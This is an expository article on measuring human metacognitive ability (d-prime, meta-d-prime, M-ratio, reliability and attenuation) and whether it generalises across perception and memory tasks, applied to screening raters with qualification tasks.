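# Metacognitive ability across domains and the screening of raters with qualification tasks

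## Confidence, accuracy and the idea of a general self-monitoring ability

Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking. It ranges from planning how to revise for an exam to noticing that one has misread a sentence, but most experiments that compare people use a narrow form of it, in which a person answers a question and then reports how confident they are in the answer. Psychologists have collected such reports since the early days of their field. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) cites an early conclusion by the psychologist Henmon, largely supported by later research, that confidence and accuracy go together on the whole but confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy. Confidence is a better index of accuracy in some people than in others.

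Before an organisation hires an annotator or seats an expert on a panel, it may set a qualification task, a batch of items whose answers it already knows. Candidates who pass move on to the target task, the real work, whose answers nobody has checked. Suppose a candidate does well on the qualification task and can also tell which of her answers are likely to be wrong. The organisation would like to rely on this ability in the target task, accepting the answers she is sure of and sending the doubtful ones to a second person. Whether that is safe depends on whether the ability is general or limited to the kind of material in the qualification task.

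### Three raters with the same accuracy

Three imaginary raters, Ana, Ben and Cora, work through the same 400 items. For each item, they choose one of two answers, A or B, and then mark the choice "sure" or "unsure". Each rater gets 300 items (75%) right.

| Rater | Right answers | "Sure" when right | "Sure" when wrong | "Sure" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 56% | 30% | 50% |
| Ben | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
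| Cora | 75% | 80% | 61% | 75% |

*Confidence level* is a person's average confidence, whether or not their answers are right. (Much of the literature calls it metacognitive bias.) Ben and Cora have the same level, and Ana's is lower. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Ben has none, because he is as sure of his wrong answers as of his right ones. Ana and Cora have some, in equal amounts, although Ana is less confident.

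That last claim holds even though the gap between Ana's two percentages is 26 points and Cora's is only 19, and the plain correlation between being sure and being right is 0.23 for Ana and 0.19 for Cora. Fleming and Lau warn against this kind of measure because a person's general readiness to say "sure" changes the result even when the underlying discrimination stays the same. In their extreme case, someone rates every answer as doubtful out of modesty, so the ratings can't show what the person might have been able to tell apart. A single overall self-rating, such as a candidate's answer when a screener asks how good she is at this sort of thing on a scale of 1 to 10, also mixes her confidence level with her sensitivity. Separating the two requires a confidence rating on every item.

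### d′, meta-d′ and the M-ratio

A proper measure of sensitivity starts from first-order performance, meaning how well someone does the task itself, confidence aside. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions that rest on noisy evidence, expresses it as a number written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, give the formula:

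d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

When there are two possible answers, A and B, either can be treated as the signal. If A is the signal, the hit rate is the share of items with correct answer A on which the rater picks A, and the false-alarm rate is the share of items with correct answer B on which the rater picks A. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. If A is right on 200 of the 400 items and Ana picks it on 150 of those, her hit rate is 0.75. She also picks A on 50 of the other 200, so her false-alarm rate is 0.25. Since z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.25) is −0.674, her d′, the difference between them, is about 1.35.

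The subtraction removes any bias towards one answer. A rater who favours A might have a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.38. He is right 73.5% of the time, slightly less often than Ana, but his d′ is about 1.34, practically the same as hers.

Maniscalco and Lau's meta-d′ expresses metacognitive sensitivity in these same units. It compares a rater with an ideal rater whose confidence draws on all the evidence that went into her answers. When the ideal rater's d′ is zero, she is guessing and cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones. As d′ rises, she can be sure of more of her right answers and fewer of her wrong ones. For each value of d′, the theory gives a curve of attainable pairs (how often she is sure when right, how often she is sure when wrong), and the curves for different values do not cross. A real rater's pair therefore falls on one curve, and the d′ for that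 curve is the rater's meta-d′. Ana's pair, 56% and 30%, falls on the curve for about 1.08. So does Cora's, 80% and 61%, which is why the two count as equally sensitive. Ben's meta-d′ is zero.

The measure is not limited to simple laboratory stimuli. *Contested science* applies it to people's interpretations of scientific evidence. As before, zero means that confidence separates correct interpretations from incorrect ones no better than chance, and a negative value means it does so worse than chance.

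*Metacognitive efficiency* is sensitivity relative to how well the person does the task. It is usually measured with the M-ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′, which is 1.08 / 1.35, or 0.80, for both Ana and Cora. Fleming and Lau interpret an M-ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the available evidence between the decision and the confidence rating, which would put Ana's loss at 20%. An ideal rater who had Ana's d′ and, like her, was sure of 56% of their right answers would be sure of 24% of their wrong ones, while Ana is sure of 30%.

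The division is needed because sensitivity rises when a task gets easier, even if the person's self-monitoring has not changed. So if people who are good at one task also tend to be good at another, their sensitivity scores will correlate across the two tasks even when their self-monitoring in one is unrelated to their self-monitoring in the other. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, measured the effect of difficulty in three existing datasets from visual tasks. Between the hardest and the easiest items, meta-d′ rose by 2.47 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the M-ratio fell by 0.18. The division therefore removes nearly all of the dependence on difficulty but slightly overcorrects.

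The M-ratio has weaknesses, some of which matter for screening. It becomes erratic when people are close to guessing, because its divisor, d′, approaches zero. For example, a meta-d′ of 0.1 over a d′ of 0.001 gives an M-ratio of 100. Rahnev advises keeping d′ above 1, which corresponds to about 69% correct. He also cautions against reading a value below 1 literally as lost evidence, since other factors affect the ratio. For instance, mixing easy and hard items, as a realistic qualification task probably would, can inflate it. Still, he finds none of the 17 measures he compared clearly better, and the M-ratio remains the default in the field.

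Efficiency is the natural candidate for an ability that a person might carry from task to task. An organiser, though, relies on sensitivity, which can fall when the target task is harder even if efficiency transfers perfectly. If Ana keeps her M-ratio of 0.80 but moves to material on which she is right only 60% of the time, a d′ of about 0.5, her meta-d′ drops to 0.4. If she is still sure of 56% of her right answers, she will now be sure of about 47% of her wrong ones, up from 30%, which makes her confidence a much less useful guide to whether she is right.

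### Choosing between two items and judging one

Experiments on confidence use two similar task formats that researchers often confuse. In a *two-alternative forced choice*, the person sees two items, side by side or one after the other, and says which is which, for example which of two words appeared on an earlier list. In a *yes/no* task, the person sees one item and classifies it, for example by saying whether a word appeared on the list. In rating work, picking the better of two chatbot replies is a forced choice, and deciding whether one reply contains an error is a yes/no judgment.

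Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, suspected that differences in task format explained some contradictory findings. A yes/no judgment requires people to hold a standard in mind, such as how familiar a word must feel to count as old. In some yes/no tasks, people's confidence is also less informative after a "no" than after a "yes", perhaps because it is hard to know how sure to be that something is absent. They ran three online experiments with 100 people each, pairing a visual task with a memory task built from the same clusters of circles. M-ratios on the two tasks correlated at 0.31 when both were forced choices, 0.07 when only the memory task was yes/no, and 0.09 when both were yes/no. The drop from 0.31 to 0.07 is only just significant on a one-tailed test, so the size of the format effect is uncertain.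 Still, the drop is large enough that a weak correlation between two tasks in different formats is poor evidence that the abilities behind them are separate.

### The two rival views

In the *domain-general* view, people draw on a common resource to evaluate their own performance on any task. In the *domain-specific* view, they use different self-monitoring components for different kinds of task. Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, compare the first to a conductor who oversees every section of an orchestra, and the second to a collection of specialised musical directors.

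Researchers can test whether metacognition relies on a common resource or separate components by comparing people across tasks. If the resource is common, someone whose confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in a memory task should also do well at this in a visual task, and the two scores should correlate across many people. If the components are separate, the scores should be unrelated. These predictions concern metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity with task performance held equal.

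Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues, in *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory*, describe a continuum from strong generality, in which one mechanism monitors everything, to strict specificity. Between them lie weak forms of generality, in which separate monitoring systems share some processes in some contexts. The paper also describes a spurious form. Attention, motivation, working memory or mood can affect both the answers and the confidence ratings in every task a person does, and the resulting correlations will look like a common monitoring ability when none exists.

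*Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* holds that the generality of metacognition probably differs between measures, so evidence that confidence level is stable across tasks does not establish whether efficiency is too. The debate is still open, and *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities*, an analysis of ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, starts from the position that the evidence from cross-task correlations is mixed.

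### Shared ability and individual prediction

Most of the research investigates whether the mind has a self-monitoring ability shared across domains. A screener needs to know whether a particular candidate's score on one task predicts her score on another, a separate question that is easily confused with the first.

A rater's score on one task can predict their self-monitoring on another even if no general ability underlies both. If Ana's confidence is informative in two tasks only because she pays close attention to whatever she does, Mazancieux, Pereira and their co-authors would call the generality spurious. An organiser could still use her score, provided she stays attentive. A good mood on the day of the test would produce the same score but be gone by the following week. Similarly, *Thinking about thinking*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, points out that even correlated metacognitive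 abilities can go with distinct patterns of brain structure.

A general ability can also exist when individual scores on different tasks predict each other poorly, because any score from a limited number of items contains noise. Mazancieux and colleagues (2020) gave 181 young adults four forced-choice tasks of 40 items each: remembering word pairs, answering general-knowledge questions, judging which of two circles held more dots, and a mental exercise with letters and numbers. Using a statistical model that fits everyone at once and allows for noise, they found correlations of 0.28 to 0.69 between people's underlying efficiencies, depending on the pair of tasks. They argue from this that metacognitive efficiency is partly general. When they instead calculated each person's M-ratio separately, the correlations were 0.05 to 0.25. At 0.25, one score accounts for about 6% of the variation in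 the other. The lower correlations are the relevant ones for an organiser who has a candidate's M-ratio from forty qualification items.

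## How the correlation between two tasks is estimated, and how noise shrinks it

Mazancieux and colleagues (2020) analyzed the same answers and confidence ratings in two ways. Both analyses estimated how closely people's efficiency on one task tracks their efficiency on another, but one gave correlations of 0.28 to 0.69 and the other gave 0.05 to 0.25. Random noise affects both estimates, and the two analyses deal with it differently.

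### From single answers to an M-ratio

For one person and one task, the analyst first counts trials by the correct answer, the person's answer, and their confidence. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017), which introduces Fleming's software for this calculation, includes an example with a three-step confidence scale, where 3 is the highest.

| | Chose A, conf. 3 | Chose A, conf. 2 | Chose A, conf. 1 | Chose B, conf. 1 | Chose B, conf. 2 | Chose B, conf. 3 |
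|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A was right | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| B was right | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 89 |

The person chose A on 170 of the 186 items where A was right and on 18 of the 146 where B was right, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. To estimate meta-d′, the analyst uses a program that compares ideal raters with different values of d′ and different thresholds. A threshold is the strength of evidence at which a rater moves up a step on the confidence scale. The program selects the ideal rater most likely to have produced these ratings, and that rater's d′ is the person's meta-d′. A three-step scale has two thresholds for each answer, so the program estimates four thresholds and one d′. An eleven-step scale has twenty thresholds, unless the analyst merges some steps first.

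Much of the noise comes from the small number of wrong answers. The person gave the top rating to 189 of 298 right answers (63%) and to 4 of 34 wrong ones (12%). If two of those four top ratings had been a step lower, the 12% would have been 6%. A 40-item test at the same accuracy would have only about four wrong answers.

The analyst repeats the fit for the second task and for everyone in the study, so each person has two M-ratios. These make one point per person on a scatter plot. The Pearson correlation, called the *observed correlation*, measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

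### The attenuation formula

A measured M-ratio is the person's true efficiency plus an error, which depends on which items happened to come up, on lapses of attention and on how a handful of wrong answers happened to be rated. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. At a reliability of 1 the scores contain no noise, and at 0 they contain nothing else. The *latent correlation* is the one that would hold between people's true efficiencies. Reliability connects the two correlations:

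observed r = true r × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Suppose the true correlation between two tasks is 0.40 and both scores have a reliability of 0.50. If true efficiency has a variance of 1 on each task, the errors add another 1, so the measured scores have a variance of 2. Errors on the two tasks are unrelated, so the covariance (the amount by which the two scores vary together) stays at 0.40. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which is √2 × √2 = 2. The observed correlation is therefore 0.20, half the true one.

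Testing more people does not undo this shrinkage. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of 0.20, and only more or better trials per person will bring the estimate closer to 0.40. Small samples are also likely to miss a correlation as low as 0.20. Mazancieux and colleagues point out that earlier studies comparing memory with perception had between 23 and 52 participants, and that most concluded the abilities were separate because their correlations were not significant. If the true correlation in the data was 0.20, a study of 52 people had about a 30% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, and a study of 23 people about 15%. An 80% chance requires roughly 194 people. A null result from one of those studies is therefore very weak evidence against a shared ability.

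To use the formula, one needs a reliability for the M-ratio, and there are two ways to measure it. *Split-half reliability* is the correlation between people's scores on the odd-numbered trials and their scores on the even-numbered ones. *Test–retest reliability* is the agreement between scores from different days, so it also counts as noise anything about a person that changes overnight. Rahnev estimated both and found them far apart. With 100 trials, the split-half reliability of the M-ratio was 0.85, and its test–retest reliability was 0.23. Here is what his test–retest figures do to a true correlation of 0.40, if both tasks are equally reliable:

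| Trials per task | Test–retest reliability of the M-ratio | Observed r when the true r is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The kind of reliability to use in the formula depends on when people do the two tasks. When they do both in one sitting, their sleep and mood that day affect both, so split-half reliability is more appropriate. A screener who tests candidates on Monday and puts them to work for the following month needs test–retest reliability. Rahnev suggests that low test–retest reliability may explain why earlier researchers failed to find correlations across domains.

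Rahnev's test–retest figures come from a single dataset, in which 70 people judged on six days whether a grid held more X's or more O's. He removed people who scored below 60% or above 95% because their metacognitive scores can be unstable, but a screener's pool would include such people. The split-half figures are doubtful for a different reason. With 50 trials, the average split-half reliability of the 17 measures he compared was 0.42. If errors on different trials are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula for lengthening a test predicts that doubling the trials would raise this to about 0.60, but his average at 100 trials was 0.86.

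Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found lower reliability in a much larger collection of experiments, the public Confidence Database. He split each person's trials in two and found that the correlation between the halves was no more than 0.6 when each half had fewer than 400 trials, around 0.7 at 400 to 600 and 0.85 at 600 to 800. (He calls this test–retest reliability, but both halves come from the same experiment.) Rahnev attributes the disagreement to the fact that many of those experiments mixed several conditions, which lowers reliability. A qualification task would usually mix conditions too.

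Average confidence is far more reliable than the M-ratio. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 120 volunteers played a 40-trial confidence game 15 times over eight weeks, and the test–retest reliability of their average confidence was 0.86. If both tasks had that reliability, a true correlation of 0.40 would shrink only to 0.34. Average confidence could therefore look much more general across tasks than the M-ratio even if the two were equally general, because forty trials are enough to measure average confidence reliably but too few for the M-ratio.

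### Four tasks of forty trials

Mazancieux and colleagues designed their study to avoid the weaknesses of earlier ones. They recruited 181 people at the university in Grenoble, 84% of them women, with an average age of 20. They expected a correlation of 0.40, a little below the 0.47 that an earlier study had found between memory and vision, and chose the sample size by looking up how many people are needed for a stable estimate of a correlation that size. Participants did the four tasks in random order and rated their confidence after every answer, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

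In the word-pair task, people saw 40 pairs of unrelated words for two and a half seconds each, then saw one word of each pair and chose its partner from two options. For the general-knowledge task, the researchers wrote 60 questions on subjects such as cinema, sport and geography, tested them on 20 people, and removed 20 questions that were too easy or too hard. In the dot task, two circles appeared for 0.7 seconds, one with 50 dots and the other with 25 to 75, and people said which had more. In the fourth task, a string such as 7A5N2 appeared for one second, and people had to add up the numbers and keep the letters, so the right choice for 7A5N2 was 14AN.

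The average d′ was 2.58 for the letters and numbers, 1.84 for the word pairs, 1.19 for general knowledge and 0.92 for the dots. For someone with no bias towards either answer, these values correspond to about 4, 7, 11 and 13 wrong answers out of 40. A typical participant's M-ratio on the letters and numbers therefore depended on how confident she was in about four wrong answers. The dots produced more errors, but the M-ratio is divided by d′, which was small for that task.

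The simple analysis computes a separate M-ratio for each person on each task and leaves out nine people whose d′ was below 0.10 on at least one task. The other analysis estimates the latent correlations with a hierarchical model. The last column of the table is the observed correlation divided by the latent one. By the attenuation formula, this ratio is the average reliability the two scores would have if noise alone explained the difference between the two correlations.

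| Pair of tasks | Latent r, hierarchical model (95% interval) | Observed r, separate M-ratios | Reliability implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.69 (0.36 to 0.94) | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Dots and letters–numbers | 0.65 (0.35 to 0.89) | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Word pairs and letters–numbers | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.63) | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.41 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
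| General knowledge and letters–numbers | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.65) | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Word pairs and dots | 0.28 (−0.03 to 0.60) | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Five of the six latent correlations have intervals that exclude zero, but only the two observed correlations at the top of the table are significant after correction for multiple tests. Readers might conclude that self-monitoring is mostly specific to the task if they saw only the separate M-ratios, but that it is substantially shared if they saw only the latent correlations.

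For dots and general knowledge, noise alone explains the gap if the reliability of the two M-ratios is about 0.30. That is plausible, since Rahnev's average reliability of 0.42 at 50 trials scales down to about 0.37 at 40. Five of the six implied reliabilities fall between 0.29 and 0.41. The sixth, 0.12, comes from an observed correlation of 0.05, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.19. With a reliability of 0.30, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.12 for that pair, well inside the interval. The two analyses are therefore consistent, and a realistic amount of noise could produce the whole difference between them.

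The researchers also checked that the latent correlations did not arise because some people were better at everything. People's d′ on the dots task was uncorrelated with their d′ on general knowledge (−0.08), yet the latent correlation between efficiencies on these two tasks was the highest of any pair.

### Estimating everyone at once

The simple analysis treats each person's M-ratio as exact, so an unreliable value from someone with three wrong answers counts as much as a more reliable one from someone with twelve. *Hierarchical estimation* instead fits a single model to everyone's data and estimates the correlation as one of its parameters. Fleming described the version for two tasks, and Mazancieux and colleagues extended it to four.

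The model has two levels. The upper level describes a population in which every person has four true M-ratios, one per task. The researchers take the logarithm of each, so that M-ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally far from 1. They assume that these four logarithms follow a four-dimensional bell curve with four averages, four standard deviations and six correlations, one for each pair of tasks. At the lower level, each person's true M-ratio and d′, together with her confidence thresholds, determine how likely she is to produce any particular set of counts like those in Fleming's example.

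The model's starting assumption is that every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. To fit the model, a sampling program draws many combinations of upper-level values, each in proportion to how plausible it is given everyone's counts. The estimate of a correlation is its average over all the draws, and the interval in the table is the shortest range that contains 95% of the draws.

A hierarchical model can recover a correlation that the simple analysis misses, because its lower level estimates how much scatter forty trials would produce even if everyone had the same ability. Any scatter beyond that must come from real differences, and the latent correlation describes only those. A person whose few errors are compatible with almost any M-ratio has little influence on the result. In effect, the model reverses the attenuation formula, dividing the observed correlation by the factor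 by which noise shrinks it.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies uncertainty. For dots and general knowledge, the interval around the observed correlation of 0.21 runs from 0.06 to 0.35. Dividing both ends by 0.30 gives a range from 0.20 to about 1.2, even though no correlation can exceed 1. The model gives a narrower interval, 0.36 to 0.94, because it weights people by how informative their data are and rules out impossible values. Even so, the true correlation could be modest or close to 1.

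### How far to trust the latent correlations

Mazancieux and colleagues tested the method on simulated participants whose true correlations they knew, taking the values from their own fitted model. At 40 trials, the hierarchical estimates were closer to the true correlations than the simple ones were. At 400 trials, the difference disappeared. Fleming had earlier simulated 100 people with a true correlation of 0.60 between two tasks and obtained an interval that contained it. However, this was one example, and he had set d′ near 2 on both tasks, a favorable level for estimating the M-ratio.

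These simulations support the claim that the simple analysis underestimates correlations when there are few trials. They are weaker evidence that 0.69 is right, because the researchers simulated the participants with the same model they then fitted to the simulated data. The simulations show that the method works if people's confidence arises as the model assumes.

There are reasons to doubt parts of that supposition. In the standard model, the evidence for A and the evidence for B are equally variable, and a person's thresholds stay fixed throughout the task. Fleming calls such a model of confidence "at best incomplete, and untenable in certain circumstances", and cites findings that people shift their thresholds during a task. Mazancieux and her co-authors doubt that a single scale of evidence suits memory, where people sometimes recollect a word outright and sometimes only find it familiar.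 Because the model uses logarithms, which exist only for positive numbers, it also excludes people whose confidence is worse than chance, yet Guggenmos found negative M-ratios in 2.4% of people with at least 400 trials and in 4% of people in studies with fewer than 200.

The number of trials is a bigger concern. When Fleming simulated groups of 20 people, hierarchical estimation controlled false positives unless each person had fewer than 50 trials. Those simulations concerned a group's average M-ratio, which is easier to estimate than a correlation. The Grenoble participants had 40 trials per task, and the researchers call for a replication with more trials.

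The average d′ in the dot task was 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.39, so probably more than half the participants were below 1, the minimum Rahnev recommends, and about one in seven were below 0.5. In a simulation by Guggenmos, the reliability of the M-ratio at 60% correct was only 0.2 with 250 trials, and it took about 1,000 trials to reach 0.6. The two highest latent correlations in the table, 0.69 and 0.65, both involve the dot task. They may still be right, because the same two pairs also have the highest observed correlations, and noise confined to one task lowers an observed correlation. But these two estimates depend most on the model's correction for noise, so an error in that correction would distort them most.

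The standard hierarchical model also treats each person's measured d′ as exact. With 40 trials, d′ is measured with error, which passes into the M-ratio, and the model counts it as a real difference between people. This probably lowers the latent correlations, because the errors on one task are unrelated to those on another.

Testing participants on both tasks in one session could instead inflate the correlations between tasks, making the ability look more general than it is. The model removes the noise of having few trials, but it cannot distinguish a participant who was tired all afternoon from one with low ability. The difference between Rahnev's split-half and test–retest reliabilities suggests that much of what looks like a stable ability within a session does not last to another day.

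The researchers also departed from their preregistration, the public plan they filed before collecting data. They had planned to measure each person's sensitivity by the area under a curve (AUROC2), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC2 rises with d′, as meta-d′ does, so the M-ratio was the better choice. They disclosed the change in the paper and reported the original analyses in a supplement. The idea of using the hierarchical model came from Mazancieux's visit to Fleming's laboratory in 2018, after the data had been collected. Because the plan changed after that point, even for a good reason, the count of five intervals out of six is best read as an exploratory result that a preregistered study has yet to confirm.

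The existence of some shared efficiency is better supported than its size. Most of the intervals exclude zero, and most of the identified errors (noisy d′ values, few trials) would tend to hide a correlation. The ranking of the pairs is much less secure, since the interval for the lowest latent correlation, −0.03 to 0.60, overlaps widely with the interval for the highest. The researchers suggest that dots correlate more with general knowledge than with word pairs because people can sense how hard an item is in both the dots and general knowledge tasks, but the data do not establish that the two correlations differ.

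### One candidate's score

Hierarchical estimation improves estimates for the population much more than it improves a particular person's score. Guggenmos compared hierarchical and ordinary estimates of M-ratio across the Confidence Database and found no detectable gain in reliability, although his simulations had predicted a gain at high accuracy with few trials. The hierarchical scores also depended more strongly on d′. Hierarchical estimation pulls each person's score towards the group average, which removes absurd values but cannot add information about her that her forty answers did not contain. Because each score depends partly on other people's data, Fleming warns against entering the scores into ordinary significance tests, which assume independence. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain-imaging study,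 used the hierarchical model for group averages but fitted each person separately when correlating individuals.

Suppose a candidate scores an M-ratio of 1.1 on forty qualification items, in a pool with an average of 0.8. If the reliability is 0.30, the best estimate of her true M-ratio lies 30% of the way from the average to her score, at 0.89, so most of her apparent advantage is probably luck. Guggenmos found that with fewer than 400 trials in each half of the data, a person's M-ratio in one half was on average no closer to their M-ratio in the other half than to the average of everyone in the study.

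By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising reliability from 0.30 to 0.80 takes about 370 items, which fits Rahnev's advice to collect at least 400 trials per person when studying individual differences. But adding items to a session reduces only the noise within that session. At Rahnev's test–retest figure of 0.42 for 400 trials, a screener would need about five separate days of 400 items each to reach 0.78. Reliability may also depend on how people report confidence. Among studies in the Confidence Database with at least 400 trials, Guggenmos found an average reliability of 0.83 where people gave their answer and their confidence in a single response, and 0.51 where they rated confidence afterwards. Other differences between the studies could explain this gap, but a screener could easily try the single-response format.

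The screener wants to predict the candidate's true efficiency on the target task, over hundreds of items, so only the noise in the qualification score matters. With only one reliability in the attenuation formula, the correlation between the qualification score and true efficiency on the target task is the latent correlation times the square root of the score's reliability. For dots and general knowledge this is 0.69 × √0.30, or 0.38, which is higher than the observed 0.21 but well below the latent 0.69. For a pair of tasks with a latent correlation of 0.41, it is 0.22.

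Suppose the candidate's score on the dots task is one standard deviation above the average and the latent correlation is 0.69. The best prediction places her true efficiency on general knowledge 0.38 standard deviations above the average. The uncertainty around that prediction has a standard deviation of 0.93, compared with 1.00 for someone untested, so the screener knows only slightly more about her self-monitoring on other material than before the test. Selecting high scorers from a large pool can still be worthwhile, and a later section calculates the benefit.

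## Evidence from perception and memory tasks

Studies comparing people's self-monitoring across domains have most often paired a visual task with a memory task. In 2013, two teams published such comparisons and reached opposite conclusions.

McCurdy, Maniscalco and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomical Coupling between Distinct Metacognitive Systems for Memory and Visual Perception*, tested 34 people. In the visual task, participants compared the contrast of two gratings (patches of light and dark stripes). In the memory task, they studied a list of words, then saw two words side by side and chose the one from the list. People with a higher M-ratio on one task tended to have a higher one on the other.

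In *Medial and lateral networks in anterior prefrontal cortex support metacognitive ability*, Baird, Smallwood and colleagues tested 52 people. Their visual task was also a forced choice between gratings, but in their memory task people saw one word at a time and said whether it was old or new. They found no correlation between metacognitive ability on the two tasks. In a UC Santa Barbara article about the work, *Researcher Reveals the Brain Connections Underlying Accurate Introspection*, Baird concludes that someone can be good at reflecting on their memory and poor at reflecting on their perception, or the reverse.

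The two teams used different formats for the memory task and may have used different measures. *Human Metacognition Across Domains* (Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues, 2018) lists Baird's measure as AUROC2, which rises with task performance, but Lee and colleagues describe the M-ratio as the main measure in both studies.

### Three experiments with the same circles

Lee and colleagues designed the first two of their three online experiments to repeat the 2013 studies with more people. They recruited 100 participants for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid them $4 for about an hour's work, plus a $1 bonus if they outperformed the previous participant. These participants resemble paid annotators more closely than a university sample does.

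Both earlier teams used gratings for vision and words for memory, so their tasks differed in material as well as in domain. Lee and colleagues built every task from clusters of black-outlined circles. In the forced-choice visual task, people saw two clusters for about half a second and chose the one with the larger circles on average. In the forced-choice memory task, they studied four clusters for between 4.5 and 11.5 seconds. On each of the next four trials, they saw one of those clusters beside a new one and picked the one they had studied.

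The yes/no versions showed a single cluster. For the visual task, people first looked at ten examples of "medium" clusters, then judged whether the circles in each new cluster were bigger or smaller than in the examples. For the memory task, they said whether the cluster was one of the four they had studied. They rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after every answer. Everyone did 120 trials of each task.

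A staircase, which makes the task harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones, kept people near 75% correct by adjusting the difference in circle size in the visual task and the study time in the memory task. This matters because when people differ widely in d′, their M-ratios also differ in how reliably they can be measured. However, a staircase mixes easy and hard trials, which can inflate the M-ratio, as Rahnev warned. But all three experiments used staircases, so inflation alone would not easily explain a correlation that appeared in only one of them.

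The researchers excluded statistical outliers and people with accuracy outside 60% to 90%, a d′ below 0.5 or a negative meta-d′. The table gives the correlations between M-ratios before and after these exclusions. The intervals were calculated from the correlations and the sample sizes.

| Visual task | Memory task | People kept | r (95% interval) | r with all 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | 96 | 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48) | 0.25 |
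| Forced choice | Yes/no | 93 | 0.07 (−0.13 to 0.27) | 0.01 |
| Yes/no | Yes/no | 94 | 0.09 (−0.11 to 0.29) | 0.10 |

The top row reproduces McCurdy's positive result, and the middle row reproduces Baird's null result with nearly twice as many people. The bottom row tests whether scores correlate whenever the two tasks share a format, which would explain the other two rows. Scores did not correlate when both tasks were yes/no, so Lee and colleagues concluded that something about yes/no judgments hides the correlation.

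Earlier findings fit this conclusion. In *Domain-specific and domain-general processes underlying metacognitive judgments*, Fitzgerald, Arvaneh and Dockree (2017) also matched their stimuli closely across perception, memory and attention tasks, and used a staircase to control performance. They found no correlation between tasks in the accuracy of people's confidence, and inferred that the tasks rely on separate systems. But their perception and memory tasks were both yes/no. Lee and colleagues point out that two further studies also found no correlation, and that both paired a forced-choice visual task with a yes/no memory task, as Baird's 2013 study had.

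The evidence for an effect of format is weaker than the table suggests, because the three intervals overlap considerably. The drop from the top row to the middle row has a one-tailed p of 0.04, which would be about 0.08 on a two-tailed test. Lee and colleagues did not report the same test for the top and bottom rows, but their figures give a two-tailed p of about 0.13. Format is a plausible reason for the disagreement between the 2013 studies, but these experiments do not establish that it is the cause.

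### Confidence after a "no"

To find the source of the problem within the yes/no tasks, Lee and colleagues fitted meta-d′ separately to the trials people answered "yes" and those they answered "no". In the memory task paired with the forced-choice visual task, meta-d′ averaged 1.51 after a "yes" and 0.99 after a "no", so people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones much better when they thought they recognised a cluster. In the experiment with two yes/no tasks, the memory figures differed in the same direction (1.30 and 1.11), but the difference was not significant.

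Their explanation depends on the difference between detecting something and classifying it. People who recognise a cluster can judge how sure to be by how familiar it feels. Those who answer "no" have only the lack of familiarity to go on, which could mean that the cluster is new or that the memory has faded. The visual yes/no task does not have this asymmetry, because small circles are as visible as large ones. Consistent with this, meta-d′ in that task was about the same for both answers, 1.17 after "bigger" and 1.29 after "smaller".

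If noisy confidence after a "no" hides the correlation between vision and memory, the correlation should reappear when the analysis uses only "yes" trials. In the experiment with two yes/no tasks, meta-d′ in vision and memory correlated significantly after "yes" (0.24) but not after "no" (0.15). Meta-d′ for "yes" answers in the memory task also correlated with overall meta-d′ in the visual task, at 0.21 in that experiment and 0.19 (p = 0.06) in the one with a forced-choice visual task.

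This is suggestive, but with 100 people the gap between 0.24 and 0.15 could easily arise by chance. The researchers also devised the analysis after the main results were in, and they used meta-d′, which does not correct for how well each person did the task. The account is best treated as a reasonable hypothesis. A rater who reports no error in a text is also reporting an absence, so if Lee and colleagues are right, her confidence in that report will be a weaker guide to its accuracy than her confidence in an error she has found.

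### What the small studies could have detected

One published result conflicts with the account based on format. The brain-imaging study *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* used forced choices for both vision and memory, and found no significant correlation between metacognitive ability in the two among its 24 participants. In response, Lee and colleagues calculate that a study of 24 people would have a 22% chance of detecting the correlation of 0.25 that they found in all 100 people.

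The same reasoning applies to studies that support their view. If the true correlation were 0.25, a study with McCurdy's 34 participants would have about a 29% chance of a significant result, and one with Baird's 52 about a 42% chance. A positive finding from the smaller study and a null from the larger one would therefore not be surprising even if format made no difference. Lee's forced-choice experiment is the best evidence that the correlation exists in that format, mainly because of its size.

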